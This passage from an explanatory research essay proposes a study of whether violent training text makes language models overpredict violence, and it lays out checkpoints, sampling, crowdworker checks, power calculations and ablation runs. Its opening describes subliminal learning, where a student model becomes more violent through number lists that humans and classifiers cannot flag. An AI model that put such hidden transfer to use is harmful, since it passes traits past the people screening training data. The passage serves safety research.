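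Nobody fully understands how this works. According to Nature Asia, it happens mainly when the teacher and student are copies of the same model. This suggests that the lists carry traces of the teacher's internal numbers that only a near-identical model can pick up, which would explain why a person reading the lists, or a classifier searching them for violence, would find nothing.

Later papers differ on how general the effect is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the basic result for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, with somewhat different measurements. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. If that is right, the effect may pose little risk to a company that retrains all of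 a model's numbers.

Even so, the experiment shows that a model can become more violent without training on any new violent text. A developer whose assistant starts recommending murder therefore can't assume that the latest training data contained violent text, particularly if that data includes another model's output.

It doesn't show that violent text is entirely unnecessary. The teacher and student models had both been through ordinary pretraining, which includes crime reports and thrillers, and a model trained on no text about murder could hardly suggest one. The number lists changed how likely the student was to give an answer it could already have written.

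## A complete test, step by step

No published study seems to have measured reporting bias, amplification and the post-training shift for the same kind of event in the same contexts. One study could now measure all three, because some developers publish a model's training text along with its base and assistant versions. Researchers would cut off passages of that text just before the outcome, then compare the original endings with endings written by models and by recruited people.

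### Choosing the model

By late 2026, at least four families offered public training data and checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from before and after post-training:

| Family | Parameters | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | Base and each stage of post-training |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7 and 32 billion | Base and each stage of post-training |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 and 70 billion | Base and each stage, for the smaller model |
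| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | Every major stage of training |

The first two families come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists their checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints for the smaller Apertus model, which the Swiss AI Initiative developed. Instella-MoE's developers describe their release in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

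The best models to test are probably Olmo 3's larger base model and Olmo 3.1 Instruct, the assistant made from it. Ai2 has sorted their main training collection, Dolma 3, by the 24 topics and 24 formats that Wettig and colleagues defined. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports that two researchers sampled 5.68 million of Dolma 3's 1.26 billion documents across all 576 combinations of topic and format. A similar sample would supply diaries, news reports and stories.

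Searching the text for phrases would be less useful because Infini-gram, a search engine for training text, counts exact matches. A search for "walked home from the pub" would miss a passage about a man staggering back from a pub called the Crown. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* also lists indexes for OLMo 2's data but none for Dolma 3.

If a model recited the original endings from memory, its amplification would look close to zero. Recitation is unlikely for ordinary passages. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted copies of sentences from novels in OLMo 2's training data and found that, below about 1,000 copies, repetition had at most a faint effect on how well the models predicted a sentence. Researchers can leave out famous passages and check the continuations for copying with the method in *OLMoTrace* (2025), which finds exact matches between a model's output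 and its training text.

Two details of Olmo 3's training affect the measurements. The developers repeated the highest-quality web pages up to seven times and dropped many of the worst, so the sample must come from the final mixture, not the larger pool it was drawn from. They also trained the base model on 100 billion tokens of midtraining data, which deliberately included instructions and examples of reasoning, according to *Olmo 3*. Some of the change from predictor to assistant may therefore happen before post-training starts. Also testing the checkpoint from the end of pretraining would show how much.

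### Openings in four genres

The study needs everyday scenes (someone cooks dinner), ambiguous disputes (two neighbours argue about a fence) and openly tense scenes (a man pulls a knife). For each type, researchers find passages in diaries, news reports and short stories from the training text, and cut each passage before the outcome. They keep the 200 words before the cut as the opening and the 100 words after it as the original ending. The person or program that picks the passages must see only the words before the cut, or the sample could favour violent endings, much as Gehman and colleagues' sentences favoured toxic ones.

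Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, built a collection in a similar way. They gave models the first 500 words of each of 500 English texts and kept the rest for comparison. The models included the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so counting the violence in these continuations would make an easy pilot. With 500 texts, the pilot could distinguish a rate of 10% from 16%, but not 1% from 2%. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a larger collection, with about 8,290 texts in each of six genres, including news, fiction and blogs. Measuring amplification with either collection would require matched passages from the models' own training text.

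Passages from different genres also differ in subject, since novelists seldom describe a dispute that leads nowhere. Researchers should therefore write a smaller set of openings in which the situation stays the same and only the genre changes:

| Genre | Invented opening |
|---|---|
| Diary | "Tuesday. Martin came round about the fence again while I was making tea. I went out and" |
| News report | "Two neighbours who met on Tuesday to discuss a garden fence" |
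| Short story | "Martin was already at the fence when Paul came out of the house. Paul" |
| Factual forecast | "Out of 10,000 arguments between neighbours about a fence, the number in which someone threw a punch was" |

We test several genres to distinguish a model that has learned that novels are violent from one that predicts violence everywhere. A good predictor should put more fights in stories than in diaries, because human authors do. It would be worrying if the model put more fights in diaries than real diarists do.

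The headline of a news report usually gives away the outcome, so researchers have to remove it and cut off the first sentence just before the verb. Diaries are hard to find, and most of those on the web are public blogs, which may leave out violence at home.

A forecast produces a number that researchers can compare with the real-world rate. Asking how many arguments led to punches may suggest that many did, so for half of the forecasts, researchers should ask how many arguments ended peacefully.

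The effect of post-training could also depend on genre. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that instruction tuning left the style of informational writing much the same but made the style of fiction more extreme. If its effect on violence also differs by genre, an average over all genres could fail to show that.

### Collecting the continuations

Each passage already has its author's ending. A recruited person writes a second ending, and the base model and the assistant each generate ten more, at a temperature of 1 and without discarding unlikely tokens. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) used the same settings to have models continue stories from their first sentences.

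Assistants need an instruction to continue the text, because Milička and colleagues found that they otherwise tended to analyse or summarise it. The instruction might change how much violence a model writes, so the base model should also get it in a second run.

To estimate the real-world rate of violence, researchers can use victim surveys for everyday scenes and camera footage for street disputes. Where no real-world rate exists, they can still measure amplification and the post-training shift.

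Recruited people may secretly use an AI assistant. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, and 44% had noticed this in text they had collected. The rate depends heavily on where researchers recruit. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected under 10% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific of using an assistant, but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

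Such cheating could reverse the study's conclusion. Suppose people put violence in 2% of their continuations, but 80% of the "human" sample comes from an assistant that never writes any. The measured human rate falls to 0.4%, and a model that matches real people seems to write violence five times as often as they do. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which reveal pasted text. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had. But they collected those answers in mid-2025, before AI agents that can fill in web forms were widely available.

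### Judging them blind

A classifier screens all the continuations. People then read everything it flags, plus a random sample of the rest from each source to find out what it misses. They read texts from all four sources in mixed order, without knowing who or what wrote them.

Hiding the source may work better for the base model than for the assistant. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026), detection software rated base models' continuations as much more human than instruction-tuned models'. Human judges may recognise an assistant's style too, so they should guess the source of each text after coding it. If the assistant looks peaceful only in texts the judges identified correctly, their expectations may have influenced the coding.

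### How many continuations the study needs

Suppose the aim is an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times0.0295}{0.0001}\approx 2{,}300$$

continuations from each source, if all of them are independent. Ten continuations of one opening aren't, because some openings lead to violence much more often than others. With a correlation of 0.3 between continuations of the same opening, the number has to rise by a factor of $1+(10-1)\times0.3=3.7$, to about 8,600 from each model, or ten for each of 860 openings. Generating more from the same openings would help little. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of continuations of one opening are worth only 3.3 independent ones.

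In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions about each passage. His sample-size formula also covers sources that provide different numbers of answers. Since each passage has only one original ending, comparing the training text with the base model takes about 1,350 passages. Analysing the difference passage by passage could reduce this to about 1,000, if the passages that tend to turn violent in the text also tend to do so in the model's continuations (a correlation of 0.5).

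A reasonable plan would be to use 1,350 everyday scenes in each of the three narrative genres. Disputes and tense scenes need fewer, perhaps 450 and 150 per genre, because violence is more common in them. That makes 5,850 passages in total, and each model would continue every passage ten times, for 58,500 continuations. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey. At that price per continuation, one human continuation of each passage would cost about $7,300 before the recruitment site's fees.

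Testing three kinds of scene in three genres takes nine tests, and any of them could show amplification by chance. If the tests were independent and the model amplified nothing, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 37%. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that corrects for multiple comparisons and for grouped answers.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on all similar questions. The second matters here because the aim is to learn about disputes in general, not just these 450. To estimate it, NIST demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For a yes-or-no outcome such as violence, these statistical models usually work in log-odds. Their estimates describe a typical opening,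 so researchers should convert them into average rates across openings before comparing them with the real-life rate.

### A worked result

Suppose that the study finds these rates of violence for disputes in the street. All the numbers are invented.

| | Diaries | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 2% | 2% |
| Training text | 3% | 30% |
| Base model | 6% | 30% |
| Assistant | 1% | 10% |
| **Reporting bias (log-odds)** | +0.4 | +3.0 |
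| **Amplification** | +0.7 | 0 |
| **Post-training shift** | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| **Total** | −0.7 | +1.7 |

The amplification in diaries, for example, is

$$\ln\frac{0.06}{0.94}-\ln\frac{0.03}{0.97}=0.72.$$

This base model writes five times as many fights in stories as in diaries, but its stories are only as violent as the ones it was trained on. It amplifies violence only in the diaries. With 450 passages, the 95% interval for the 0.72 would run from about 0.1 to 1.3. That is good evidence of some amplification, but its size remains uncertain.

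Someone who tested only the assistant's diaries would find half as much violence as in real life. They would miss the doubling in the base model and might conclude that training on violent text had done no harm.

### What different results would mean

Researchers should write down their interpretations before collecting any data. These are the main possibilities:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
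| The base model matches the text in every genre, but the text is far more violent than life | The model has learned what people write. The exaggeration comes from reporting bias. |
| The base model exceeds the text in diaries but not in stories | Violence has spread from violent genres into ordinary ones. This would be the strongest support for the worry. |
| The base model exceeds the text by a similar amount in every genre | The model amplifies violence generally. |
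| The base model matches the text, diaries are close to life and the forecasts are accurate | This counts against the worry. The model predicts violent stories without expecting violence in ordinary life. |
| The assistant falls below life in disputes and tense scenes | Post-training has overcorrected, and the assistant may underestimate danger. |
| Post-training reduces violence in everyday scenes but increases it in tense ones | Post-training has sharpened the predictions instead of penalising violence. |

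A result is evidence against the worry only if the study was precise enough to detect a problem. Suppose that violence follows 1% of everyday openings in both the text and the base model's continuations. With 1,350 passages, the interval for amplification would run from about −0.6 to +0.6 in log-odds. That would just exclude a doubling, which is 0.7, but not a 50% increase.

### Training the same model with and without violent text

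To find out whether violent text causes any exaggeration, researchers need to train versions of the same small model on different text. The first version uses the ordinary mixture. For the second, they replace violent documents with peaceful ones on the same topic and in the same format. For example, they might replace a report of a murder trial with one about a contract dispute. For the third, they keep the violent documents but replace an equal number of peaceful ones, to check whether the swapping itself has an effect. Training each version three times from different random starting points would give some idea of how much results vary by chance.

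Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) presents open base models suited to this test, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and public data and code. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 192 chip-hours. Nine runs would take about 1,700 chip-hours and cost around $8,600 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. Finding the violent documents would add to the cost, because a classifier has to process hundreds of billions of tokens, and it will still miss some of the violence. If it misses 39% of the violent documents, as Mendu and colleagues' detector did for harmful pages, the "peaceful" model will still be trained on a good deal of violence, and the experiment will probably underestimate the effect.

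Researchers could also use a larger model to test whether reading about violence more often changes a model's attitude to it. They would give both versions the same post-training and ask each how justifiable violence is. If the version that had read more violence rated it as more justifiable, that would be direct evidence for the weakest step in the original argument. Tice and colleagues' models could answer questions of this kind. Training two such models would take 20,000 chip-hours each and cost about $80,000 in total, at the $2 an hour that Ai2 used to estimate the cost of Olmo 3.

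Experiments on small models can't show what happens in large ones. Small models may put violence in quiet scenes only because they make poor use of the opening, which larger models use better. Running the experiment at several sizes would show whether the effect shrinks as models grow. Ai2 found that a trend fitted to the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points, but violence may not follow such a regular trend, and the best current models are far larger than these. A model with 275 million parameters also can't give useful advice or lead a country in a wargame, so experiments at that size can't show whether violent text changes how an assistant behaves.
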